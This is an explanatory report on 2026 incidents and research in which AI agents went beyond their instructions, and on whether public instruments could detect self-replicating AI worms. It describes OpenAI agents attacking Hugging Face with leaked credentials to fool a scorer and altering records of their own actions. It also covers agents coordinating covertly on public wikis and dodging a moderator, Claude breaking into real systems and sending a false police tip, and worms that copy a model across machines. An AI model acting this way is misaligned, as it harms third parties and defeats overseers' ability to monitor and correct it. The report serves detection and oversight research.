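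Reports that the agents were probing Hugging Face as early as May are partly right. On 13 May an agent used a leaked credential to look for a file on the site. On 26 May other agents used leaked credentials to create a repository and run a small program there. OpenAI says the 26 May activity came from unrelated research, and that the company has no evidence connecting it to the July intrusion. There may still be an indirect link, because OpenAI trained the model that led the July attack while agents were using the message board.

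### What METR and Redwood found

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face could see thousands of actions from many short-lived machines in its logs, but only OpenAI's records could show how many agents were behind them.

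Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI says the agents attacked Hugging Face to find solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined in to help the group. As the attack grew, 533 agents were active on the message board, and over 90% of them soon took part.

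At least a fifth of the agents in the researchers' dataset showed a clear interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small successful falsifications. But OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records. Either way, an investigator would benefit from checking an agent's transcript against something the agent can't edit, such as another company's logs.

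The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. These were so long that the researchers used AI agents to read much of them, though they describe the agents as often unreliable. OpenAI didn't pay the researchers but gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they write that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

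OpenAI also set the scope, which excluded the events of May and the company's own response. The account of the missed warnings therefore depends on what OpenAI has said. It is credible because it embarrasses the company, but no independent party has confirmed that the list of warnings is complete.

### Anthropic searches its old tests

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began checking its past security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had broken into real organisations' systems in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed. The earliest cases dated from April. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

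The six runs affected three organisations. Anthropic initially reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. One had lost credentials and had several hundred rows of its data exposed. A real attacker might have left similar traces, so the victims' failure to notice would be worrying even if no AI had been involved.

The review also missed a case because the AI agent it relied on to find the relevant transcripts overlooked a set of them. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, which dated from January. It then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

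Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to believe its targets were simulated. In September it concluded that Claude had been reckless and had discounted strong evidence that the systems were real. Outsiders had to rely on the first explanation for six weeks because Anthropic held nearly all the transcripts.

Both companies have since said that better monitoring could catch such behaviour. OpenAI says its current system, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI may be right, but it is judging a known attack in hindsight. When Anthropic tested a similar monitor on its own incidents, the monitor missed the one Anthropic considers most worrying because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.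 Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught such behaviour in tests.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which an outside tester, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

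### A false tip in a spam folder

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes less serious incidents, some on US government websites. In one, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a false tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which Claude said it had seen someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description.

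Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police only then found the tip in their own records, marked as spam. They called the delay "unacceptable".

The spam filter kept the tip from misleading an investigation, but it also reduced the chance that someone would read the tip and notice the mistake about the description. Even an attentive officer would probably have suspected a prankster, since people send false tips too. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring can catch such behaviour.

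### Did any public instrument see these events?

PyPI, the public registry for Python software, did detect part of one incident. In the case that Anthropic's monitor missed, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to PyPI. The registry's automatic security systems removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real computers had run it. Anthropic gives no sign that anyone at PyPI knew an AI model had written the program until the company passed on the details.

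A network telescope might have recorded another of Anthropic's incidents, in which Claude scanned about 9,000 targets. If Claude had sent one probe to each of 9,000 random addresses, Merit Network's telescope would have had a 65% chance of receiving at least one. But Claude was looking for a substitute for a particular company, so it may well have picked addresses in use, which telescopes don't monitor. Any probe that did reach the telescope would also have looked like any other scan.

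Telescopes had even less to record in the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents used working credentials to attack a known site. An internet-wide scan could have found the load balancers (servers that distribute incoming traffic) that agents set up in OpenAI's cloud on 19 July, but companies create load balancers all the time.

The agents kept commands and stolen data in public datasets on Hugging Face's own site, where anyone who knew which datasets to open could have read them. OpenAI's report doesn't mention any outsider doing so, although outside researchers did find messages that OpenAI's agents had left on a German wiki.

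## OpenAI's agents on a German wiki: detection by outside researchers

On 4 September 2026, four researchers reported that another group of OpenAI's agents had left about 18,000 posts on public websites. Most were on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that people had edited only about 20 times in the previous ten years. Anyone could read the posts, and the site published its visitors' addresses, but the report came more than three months after the first post there.

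The researchers were Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale; Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader; Spencer Kitts; and Thomas Larsen. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agents were answering timed questions by looking things up online. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, a break of about 43 minutes, and then 65 seconds for a follow-up. The agents were supposed to read the web without writing on it, but they used the wiki to share answers.

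### Guessing where agents could write

After the attack on Hugging Face, the researchers wondered whether other agents had left traces online. Searching the whole web for machine-written text would have produced far too many results, so they asked where an agent could leave a message if its developer had tried to stop it from writing anything.

*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) quotes the researchers' description of their search. They put the question to Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, which suggested several kinds of software, including forums, bulletin boards and early wikis. When they asked for examples of each, the second wiki program it listed was UseModWiki. DseWiki appears to run on that program or a close relative. The researchers checked sites of these kinds and found the posts in late August.

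Asking an AI model may have helped because models trained on similar text could come up with similar places. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how the agents settled on this wiki. Willison suggests that later agents may have learned during training where earlier ones had left messages.

The posts were also easy to recognise because the site was so quiet. It had received twenty edits in ten years, so a burst of thousands stood out as a probe does at an unused address. In the Reuters report *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter add that the researchers identified the posters as AI agents by their superhuman speed and their focus on the sort of technical questions that AI companies use in tests.

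### Noticed early and taken for spam

The agents first tried to edit a public wiki on 11 May. On 24 May they succeeded on DseWiki, where they began by posting lists of links useful for their tasks. A moderator noticed the posts nine days later, on 2 June, and removed them as spam.

The moderator reasonably concluded that the pages were spam, since unexplained links on an old wiki usually are, and had no reason to suspect an AI company's test. But deleting the pages didn't stop the agents, and nobody had a reason to look for the source of pages they thought were spam.

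Activity surged on 16 June. The agents began writing to one another directly and, by Willison's count, made about 13,000 edits over the next week. On 19 June one of them noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. It created a backup page with a name beginning "ZZZ", which would survive longer, and told the others where to find it. This was a much better clue than the links, since a simple spam program wouldn't work out a moderator's deletion order and warn other programs. But someone still had to read those messages among thousands of others to notice it.

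An address linked to OpenAI first visited the site on 21 June. The agents abruptly stopped posting the next day, after making edits on 26 of the previous 30 days. Thirty-three addresses linked to OpenAI visited on 26 June, and the agents made a few last edits on 1 and 2 July. Von Arx and her colleagues think OpenAI discovered the message board and intervened.

If they are right, people at OpenAI were reading the improvised message board on the wiki the day before their colleagues found the ExploitGym agents' board and let that test continue. It isn't clear whether the two groups knew of each other's findings. Knowing about the wiki might have made the second board harder to dismiss as a side effect of a hacking test.

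DseWiki keeps a copy of every edit longer than 64 characters, so the researchers could use the edit history to rebuild most of the pages the moderator had deleted. They published the results with personal information removed and warned readers that anyone who opens the original site adds their own address to its public log.

Reported numbers of posts range from 13,000 to 18,000, but the counts differ in scope. The 13,000 edits cover only the busiest week. Von Arx and Slade Byrd told Reuters that they had found more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) gives roughly 17,000 for the same wiki. The 18,000 figure probably includes related wikis. All these figures are probably a little low because the shortest edits are gone.

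The number of agents is harder to estimate. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, an Ars Technica article, reports 3,700 different names, or about five posts per name. But an agent could use several names or share one with other agents, so counting names has much the same problem as counting addresses to measure a botnet.

### Whose agents were they?

About half of the names, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26", suggested a connection with OpenAI. The names were the weakest evidence, because anyone could have typed them, and the agents themselves impersonated the site's moderators.

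The addresses were somewhat better evidence. The researchers told Seetharaman and Satter that public server logs showed much of the activity coming from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. This is consistent with OpenAI being the operator but doesn't establish it, because anyone with a credit card can rent an Azure server.

A hoaxer could also have invented the timed questions, though making 13,000 edits in a week would have required a group of agents and a lot of money or patience. A more plausible alternative was that one of OpenAI's customers was running its own test on an OpenAI model. That customer could have rented servers from Azure and produced similar messages without trying to deceive anyone.

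The visits from OpenAI's addresses were the hardest evidence to fake. A browser and a server have to exchange several packets before a page loads, and the server sends its replies to the address the visitor gives. Someone who forged an OpenAI address wouldn't receive those replies without a machine on OpenAI's network or control of the route to it.

Even if the visits were genuine, they showed only that people at OpenAI were interested in the site, perhaps because someone had told them about a hoax or a misbehaving customer. The activity stopped suddenly the day after the first visit, which suggested that OpenAI could control the agents, but suspending a customer's account could have had the same effect. A hoaxer could also have watched the public visitor log and stopped when OpenAI's address appeared.

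The public evidence made it very likely that the agents ran on OpenAI's models, and fairly likely that OpenAI was running them. OpenAI confirmed its role on 5 September, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. This removed most of the doubt, because the company could check its own records and outsiders couldn't.

OpenAI's confirmation doesn't explain why the agents acted as they did. Von Arx and her colleagues had only the messages on the wiki, while OpenAI has the agents' written reasoning. The researchers couldn't tell whether the questions were part of training or testing. They believe these agents were separate from those that attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI says the two incidents were unrelated.

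The agents tried to tamper with the wiki itself. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, called this a hacking attempt, which OpenAI disputed. In a follow-up on 9 September, Satter and Seetharaman wrote that the agents' use of other websites fell short of hacking and was in some ways closer to spam.

### Volunteers look for more

Within hours of the report, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher in Germany, was sharing the addresses of other sites with similar messages. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, he had given the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the odd names and repeated phrases. He and other volunteers continued the search on a chat server called Swarmchasers.

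Other researchers compared strings of data from the German wiki with text posted elsewhere around the same time, or looked for the same obscure questions, one of which concerned cancer statistics in Iowa. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* that agents had exchanged more than 100 messages about the Iowa question on simple text-sharing sites. The agents had also made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built.

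Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer, found traces of the agents in the public statistics of a link-shortening service run by Vanderbilt University. Agents had requested one address tens of thousands of times. The statistics included their queries to an FBI site that publishes crime figures, along with someone's access key for the site. The agents had collected such keys from places where the owners had left them exposed. The FBI figures were public, so the agents didn't obtain secret records. But a search for agents can also turn up other people's credentials, as this one did.

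The investigators' totals differed:

| Who counted | Sites | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|
| Von Arx's group, in its updated report | 10 | Sites missing from the original report |
| DeGraff | At least 10 | Sites where he found the agents' messages |
| Nolan | At least 12 | New sites found by several researchers |
| Swarmchasers | At least 14 | Sites with likely agent activity |
| Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit | 18 | Undisclosed sites used between May and July |
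| Von Arx's group, as told to Reuters | 23 | Unreported sites with credible finds |

These totals can't be added together because the lists overlap. Most of the investigators found the same core group of wikis, text-storage sites and two university link shorteners. Von Arx's group gave two different totals, which suggests that the count depends heavily on how much evidence investigators require and when they stop counting. It could also depend on whether they count hosts or individual wikis, since one man, Helmut Leitner, hosts six of the affected wikis.

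All the investigators who spoke to Reuters agreed there were more than ten sites, but the reporters couldn't verify every claim. Axios reported that most finds consisted of only a handful of posts, that much of the activity lacked independent confirmation, and that volunteers hadn't traced most of the new sites to any company. As of that report, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

A long string that appeared on two obscure sites in June is good evidence of a connection, because so few people were reading the German wiki then that copying is unlikely. A similar username is weaker evidence, as is a question about Iowa's cancer rates, which a student or another company's agent might also ask. Anything posted after 4 September could be an imitation.

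Searching for known names and phrases also finds only agents that resemble the ones already discovered. A group that used different names or exchanged files through private links could easily escape such a search. Von Arx told Reuters that "we have no idea how much is out there".

### What OpenAI knew and when it spoke

OpenAI published its report on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, and neither that report nor METR's explicitly mentioned the wiki. Reuters' sources said OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks by 4 September. The visitor log suggests someone at the company had known for almost eleven weeks. Both accounts could be right if the people who stopped the agents in June didn't tell senior officials until later.

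Four people also told Reuters that people inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted efforts to investigate more widely. The company replied that claims its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident were false. Willison calls this a narrow denial. He also doubts that OpenAI would attempt a cover-up when the evidence was on dozens of public websites.

That is a fair reason for doubt, but public evidence can go unnoticed for a long time, as the false certificates for 1.1.1.1 did. OpenAI could have expected the evidence here to go unnoticed too, or it could have considered the episode too minor to announce. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is correct.

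Larsen said OpenAI should have reported the incident immediately. Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan said the company refused to answer (Fortune, 2026). Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, asked whether this proved that reporting should be compulsory.

Existing rules might not have required a report. The Next Web notes that the EU code of practice OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't clearly fit either category.

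OpenAI said it had acted in good faith by working with outside experts and disclosing relevant incidents. After the researchers' report, it acknowledged that it hadn't made the wiki episode public. It wrote on X that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. It also began a broader review of agents' activity, and said on 9 September that it had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack.

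The owners of the affected sites heard from OpenAI late. Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria, said DseWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up after the agents. OpenAI sent Leitner an unsigned email on 9 September or shortly before, a few hours after Reuters presented its findings to the company. He said the message fell well short of what he had expected. The University of Toronto, which runs one of the two link shorteners, said OpenAI had contacted it too.

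On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Fried and Sabin (2026) explain how it works in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Any employee can flag a case, which OpenAI's safety and alignment teams then review. If the case is ready for disclosure, the company will publish it within six business days. If it needs a minor investigation, publication will take up to twelve business days. Larger investigations, which will generally involve third parties, will take longer.

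OpenAI disclosed six more incidents. In one, agents working together uploaded a workbook to public file-hosting services so that others could retrieve it, despite instructions to use only local files. The upload was probably harder for outsiders to find than the wiki posts, because people usually need the exact address to open a file on such a service. OpenAI says it observed the six cases in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October 2025. The company may therefore have taken months to notice some of them.

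If the twelve-day limit had applied to the wiki case from 22 June, OpenAI would have had to publish a report around 8 July, the day before its other agents began attacking Hugging Face. The report might have prompted other companies to check their systems. But the case could well have gone to the slower track, because the agents had used other people's websites. OpenAI may publish an initial notice in such cases, but legal and security obligations can delay the details. The framework is also voluntary, and employees who think OpenAI is wrong to withhold an incident can appeal only to its senior leadership.

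## Experimental AI worms and what the instruments would see

OpenAI could stop the agents on the German wiki because it was running them. If an agent copied itself and the model it runs on to other people's machines, no company could switch it off. In 2026 three groups of researchers tested how close AI models are to copying themselves this way.

### A worm that works out its own attacks

In June 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues) described a worm driven by an open-weight language model. The worm examined each machine it found, inferred its likely weaknesses and wrote an attack to fit, whereas earlier worms carried attacks written in advance. Patching one flaw therefore wouldn't stop it. The model dated from 2025 and fitted on a single 80-gigabyte GPU, the kind of processor that runs most AI models. Copies of the worm on machines without a GPU,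 such as cameras, sent their queries to copies on machines that had one.

The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. On average, it correctly identified flaws on 31.3 machines, took over 23.1 and started a new copy of itself on 20.4. Only 44% of its attempts to take over a machine succeeded, mostly because the model wrote faulty attack code, but other copies could try again later. Three machines had flaws that became public only after the model's training. The worm looked up published information about them and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

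The copies in these runs shared a pool of GPUs to save hardware, so they didn't have to install the model on their victims. Guan and colleagues tested that step separately, giving the worm administrator passwords at the start. It installed the model and launched a copy in 68.8% of 32 attempts. The worm may therefore spread more slowly than it did in the main runs if it has to find its own computing power.

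### Copying across three continents

Palisade Research, which also runs the honeypots for AI agents, had published related tests in May, in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told models to break into a server through a flawed web application, find its login details and install a working AI model there. Claude and GPT can't copy their own weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so they copied an open-weight model instead.

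| Attacking model | Model it copied | Successful runs, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |

Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in only 6% of its runs. Some models often refused. Qwen3.5-122B did so in 77 of 124 runs, though an attacker could reword the request and try again.

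The researchers also started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada and let it run without further help. It copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. If each step had a one-in-three chance of success, all three would succeed in about 4% of attempts, so this result shows that such a chain is possible but not that it is typical.

Both groups made the targets easy. Every machine on Guan and colleagues' network had at least one planted flaw and could be reached from all the others. Palisade's targets each had a single simple flaw, and the agent didn't have to search for the next target. Neither group used active defenders, and neither worm tried to hide. Guan and colleagues left out stealth features so that their work would be less useful to criminals. Real defences would lower the success rates, but a real attacker might leave fewer traces.

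### Fifteen television boxes

In October, two Anthropic researchers reported that small models may be only months away from copying themselves across cheap household devices (Zhou and Freeman, 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*). In one of several tests of the necessary steps, they split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, according to *Claude团队又搞事*, an article on the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻.

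Another test used eight cloud machines set up to behave like Android devices. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. No model copied itself, because GLM-5.2 ran elsewhere and installed a much smaller model on the machines.

Zhou and Freeman expect models with 30 billion parameters or fewer to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate. Notes from earlier attempts could also help them. A 9-billion-parameter model got another model running on unfamiliar hardware 45% of the time at first, and up to 84% when it could read its predecessors' notes.

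Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, that the agents had been told to spread and that the target machines required no password. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) adds that the controlling model ran elsewhere. The objection about orders seems weak, because an attacker would give the same ones. The missing passwords and the outside model matter more, because they spared the agents two of the hardest steps, breaking into a machine and running the model on it. Guan and colleagues' worm did both, though in separate trials and with a model that needed data-centre hardware. None of the three groups has yet shown a model small enough to run on a TV box carrying out every step itself.

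In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat less new than it seems. Kimwolf had already spread through cheap TV boxes without AI.

An agent may spread without being told to. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three copies of Claude worked on the same software with competing goals and ended up using self-replicating malware against one another. The conflict was artificial, but Anthropic said it had designed the test to mirror behaviour it had observed in real use.

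### What one copy would emit

These experiments measured how well the agents spread, not how much traffic they produced, so the traffic of a real outbreak has to be estimated. An estimate can start with a worm that runs on a 27-billion-parameter model, the size of the most successful self-copying model in Palisade's tests.

The model's weights take up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Compressing them to 4 bits each reduces that to about 13.5 gigabytes but makes the model somewhat less accurate. The compressed file is still 33 million times the size of Slammer's single packet. Sending it takes about two minutes over a one-gigabit office connection, or an hour and a half over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second.

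Many infections wouldn't involve this transfer. Only five of the 33 machines on Guan and colleagues' network were meant to have GPUs, and copies of the worm on the others needed only the agent's software and a connection to a model. The worm made hundreds of requests to its model for each target. If it made 300, each with 40 kilobytes of text, they would total 12 megabytes, less than a minute of online video.

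The processor would be busy for much longer. If each of the 300 answers had 500 tokens, the model would write 150,000 tokens per target. A GPU producing 50 tokens a second would take 50 minutes. The 15 TV boxes would take about four and a half days, working non-stop, which fits Zhou and Freeman's estimate that such a worm would take days to double. Failed attempts would add to both times.

The number of probes depends on how the worm finds its victims. Guan and colleagues' worm scanned only its local network, so it would have sent no probes to the wider internet. A worm that probed public addresses at random would need about 23,000 probes per victim if one address in 10,000 had a flaw it could use and 44% of its attacks succeeded. If each copy found a victim every three days, it would send roughly 300 probes an hour, compared with 18,000 for a Mirai bot sending five a second.

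| Trace | Estimate for one copy | Ordinary activity that could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Probes to public addresses | 0 to 300 an hour | Routine scanning |
| Copying the model | 13.5 to 54 gigabytes per new host | Model downloads, backups |
| Requests to a model on another machine | About 12 megabytes per target | Chatbots and programming agents |
| Processor load | 50 minutes to 4.5 days per target | Other AI work on the same machine |

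### Taking the worm past each instrument

A network telescope would record nothing from a worm that stayed on local networks. If a worm sent 300 random probes an hour across the internet, one copy would reach CAIDA's telescope after about 80 minutes on average and Merit's after about 29 hours. With a thousand copies, Merit's telescope would receive a probe about every two minutes, but each infected machine would appear only about once a day, among hundreds of thousands of other scanners. Mirai's probes shared a recognisable quirk because every bot ran the same code. An AI worm could use standard scanning software or write its own each time, so its probes might have no shared quirk that distinguishes them from other scans.

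An AI worm's growth rate might not reveal it either. Early-warning systems for older worms looked for exponential growth, but Guan and colleagues' worm spread at a roughly steady rate at first. Its small network and shared GPUs may explain this, so a larger outbreak could well behave differently.

A honeypot could provide much better evidence if the worm attacked it. In Palisade's chain, every new copy received the original instructions along with the model. A honeypot that captured both would show that the intruder was an AI agent, what it was trying to do and that it was copying itself. But the honeypot would have to look worth infecting and let the break-in go quite far, without letting the new copy attack anyone else. Most honeypots are only simple imitations of servers, which a newer model might recognise as fake.

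Sinkholes would probably be useless against a worm like Guan and colleagues', because it has no central controller whose domain defenders could take over. If one GPU machine goes offline, the copies that depend on it can switch to another. Investigators could still trace connections from infected cameras and workstations to the GPU machines running the AI model for them, but only with records from the networks involved.

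DNS would contain a few traces of the worm, because some of Palisade's agents decided on their own to download the model from Hugging Face instead of copying it from the previous machine. A lookup for Hugging Face is normal from an AI server and would be odd from a television or printer, but usually only the operator of the resolver could tell where it came from. The public certificate and routing logs would probably contain no trace of the worm, because it wouldn't need a new domain or route.

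Hosting and cloud companies are in a better position to detect a worm. They can record a sudden rise in GPU use, a large transfer between two customers who have never exchanged data before, and a string of similar logins. If victims reported break-ins, Hugging Face could look for machines that downloaded the same model shortly after being broken into. A single company might still see too little to recognize a worm. Palisade's chain used four machines at three providers, and to each provider it could have looked like one customer installing a model.

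The victims' machines would hold the fullest evidence. Guan and colleagues' worm added its own login keys, reused stolen passwords from one machine to the next, and repeatedly made connections on unusual ports. An unexpected model running on an office server would also be suspicious. Security software could detect all of this, but programming agents already set off some of the same alarms, and a cheap TV box has no security software. A worm with administrator rights could also delete logs. Because their worm sometimes rewrote its own code, Guan and colleagues didn't trust its records and checked each machine from outside.

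The model downloads, busy processors and much of the agent's behaviour would therefore be hard to distinguish from ordinary AI use. The same stolen password or login key appearing at several unrelated organisations would be more likely to stand out, but someone would have to compare the organisations' records to find it. Such a match also connected the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI.

Some agents could spread without copying a model. *Personality Self-Replicators* considers agents that copy only their instructions and memory, because weight files are so large, and then run on a model that someone else provides. These text files might be a few hundred kilobytes, so copying them would not require large transfers. If the new copies used a commercial model, though, its provider could read their requests and close their accounts.

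### How many machines could carry one

Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, most with enough memory for their model. This may be a little high. They started from data-centre revenue of about $472 billion, which would buy 12 to 19 million GPUs at their reported prices of $25,000 to $40,000, and that revenue also includes networking equipment. The estimate is an upper limit on the data-centre hardware and far above the number a worm could take over, because many of these GPUs share a server with several others and many are in well-protected data centres.

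Scans find far fewer machines that are easy to reach. In January 2026 the security company SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 addresses where anyone could contact a copy of Ollama, a popular program for running models at home or at work. They collected the addresses over roughly ten months, so machines that changed address may count more than once. Some of the machines could run only small models, and someone who can send a model questions can't necessarily take over its machine. But the scans couldn't find machines behind a firewall, which a worm already inside the network might reach.

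In *ClawWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) count over 40,000 active copies of OpenClaw, an open-source program for agents that run continuously, use tools and exchange messages. They present an attack that spreads from one such agent to another. The machines running OpenClaw could carry a worm that copies only text, even without a GPU.

If a worm took over all 2 million of Kimwolf's devices and needed 15 for each copy of the model, it could run about 133,000 copies. They would produce about 52,000 tokens a second in total, at 0.39 tokens a second each. (华尔街见闻 gives 80,000, which doesn't match its other figures.) But the 15 TV boxes in Anthropic's test shared a local network, while Kimwolf's devices were scattered across people's homes. The slower connections between them would probably reduce the speed a great deal.

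None of these figures is a count of machines that are at once powerful enough, reachable and vulnerable. Tens of thousands seems plausible, but a precise estimate would be guesswork. An outbreak wouldn't need many machines, since the Witty worm infected only about 12,000.

### Fast worms and slow worms

AI could also help a person write the older kind of worm. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) study worms that destroy or encrypt data, as WannaCry did. They estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya, another 2017 worm, about $10 billion. Worse versions of either could have caused around $100 billion.

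Their risk model multiplies the number of attackers who could build such a worm by the share of them who would release it and the damage it would do. They think the main obstacle is finding an "elite exploit", an attack that works on widely used software, gives the attacker extensive control and needs no action by the victim. WannaCry and NotPetya both relied on exploits leaked from the NSA.

GovAI asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters to imagine that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months of full-time work. In this scenario:

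- The risk model puts the added damage from the first major worm at roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.
- The respondents' median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled.
- Their median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

Only 17 to 21 people answered each round of the survey, so these numbers are rough at best. They also depend on the hypothetical ability becoming widely available, by default through an open-weight model without safeguards. The median expert expected AI to reach that level in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates too late because Anthropic's Claude Mythos was so much better at developing exploits than earlier models.

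A worm with an elite exploit could spread as fast as WannaCry. Telescopes and honeypots would probably record it within minutes, as they did earlier worms, but defenders would have very little time to act. Guan and colleagues' worm was much slower, taking about five days to reach half of a small network. That would leave defenders time to respond if they recognised it.

Sceptics have good reasons to expect an AI worm to spread slowly. Its model takes time to run, powerful machines are scarce and copying the weights takes a lot of bandwidth. Operators of well-run networks also divide them into sections, which would have blocked many of the routes available in these tests. The worm would die out if owners removed copies faster than it could make new ones.

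But a slow-growing worm could still spread widely before anyone detected it. A worm that doubled every four days would grow from one copy to about 1,000 in 40 days and a million in 80, if it found enough victims. Outside researchers took three months or more to work out what was happening on the German wiki and how Kimwolf was spreading. A 13.5-gigabyte transfer might not reveal the worm either, because only someone monitoring that connection would notice it. Faster hardware and smaller models would shorten the doubling time.

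### An unannounced test

The best way to find out whether existing instruments would reveal an AI worm is to release imitation traffic without warning the people who monitor the instruments. Researchers could record the traffic of a contained worm, then reproduce it between machines whose owners had agreed to take part. The machines would send probes at the measured rate, exchange files of random data as large as a model's weights, and make the same DNS lookups. Guan and colleagues plan to publish their test network and give vetted researchers access to their worm, which would make the recordings possible.

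A few managers and an ethics board would know about the test, but the analysts wouldn't. Telescope and honeypot operators, cloud companies and national CERTs would report anything they thought was a spreading AI agent, as usual. The organisers would choose the release dates at random and vary the size of the imaginary outbreak. They would also include harmless look-alikes, such as a company installing the same model on a hundred servers, to measure false alarms.

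The main results would be the share of releases each observer recognised, how long recognition took and how many false alarms the observer raised. If an observer missed all of 30 releases, we could say with 95% confidence that it would recognise fewer than about one in ten. Finding the traffic in the archives afterwards wouldn't count as a detection.

An easier first step would be to study Palisade's chain, which crossed the public internet for almost three hours on known machines at three commercial providers. The researchers could ask those providers what their systems recorded and whether anything raised an alarm, though the providers may have deleted some of the records since May. Even a full test would cover only worms that behave like the ones researchers have built so far, and it would need repeating as models get faster and attackers change their methods.
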